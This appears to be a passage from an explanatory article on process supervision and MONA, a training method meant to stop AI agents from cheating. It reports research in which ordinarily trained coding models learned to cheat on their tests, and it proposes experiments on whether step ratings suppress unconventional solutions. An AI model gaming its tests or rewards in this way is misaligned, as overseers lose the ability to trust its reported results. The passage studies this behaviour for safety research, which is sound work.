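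Process supervision doesn't prevent cheating if training still adds up the rewards for the whole task. The ordinarily trained models in Farquhar and colleagues' coding experiment were also rated on their tests but still learned to cheat. Lindner told Filan in 2025 that "process supervision" in the training of reasoning models typically meant combining step ratings with whole-task rewards. With this combination, an early novel step can still gain from a good final result, so a novelty penalty has to be larger to suppress it.

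Much current training also rewards results directly, as Olmo 3's did. Such rewards can also narrow the range of methods a model uses, so dropping step ratings doesn't by itself protect unconventional solutions.

Lindner regards ordinary preference training as already close to MONA, because it usually optimises one response at a time. If that is right, the evidence that raters favour familiar text is only a hint of what approval training may do, because those raters judged finished answers rather than individual steps.

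Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA-trained agents will not learn "incomprehensible strategies that happen to be very good" and will, almost by definition, earn less reward than ordinarily trained ones. In their experiments, the MONA-trained agents earned less reward but performed better in reality, because the reward was flawed. But they chose tasks in which cheating was possible, so the results don't show how much performance would be lost by using MONA where the reward is accurate. Lindner expects that systems trained this way could still become significantly better than people at many tasks, but calls it "super hard to say" how good they could get.

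No published work since then appears to have measured how much performance MONA loses in a realistic task. Heath's experiments use the same small grid, and a member of the original team commented on the post that the team's core members had moved on to other work. In early 2025, the team recommended against using MONA on the systems of the day, because their risks were limited and serious cheating was rare. AI agents now do much longer work on their own, like the small research experiments in Kanke's study, so the case for waiting is weaker.

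There also seems to be no published test of whether step ratings make AI systems less likely to find unconventional solutions. Camera Dropbox would be an easy place to start, since its code is public. Researchers could add a shortcut that is better than the usual route but looks odd, subtract a fixed amount from the approval for taking it, and see how large the deduction must be before the agent stops taking it. A more realistic version would use programming problems with several correct methods, some common and some rare. One group of models would learn from people's ratings of each step and another from the final results, and the researchers would count how many good but rare methods each group still used.
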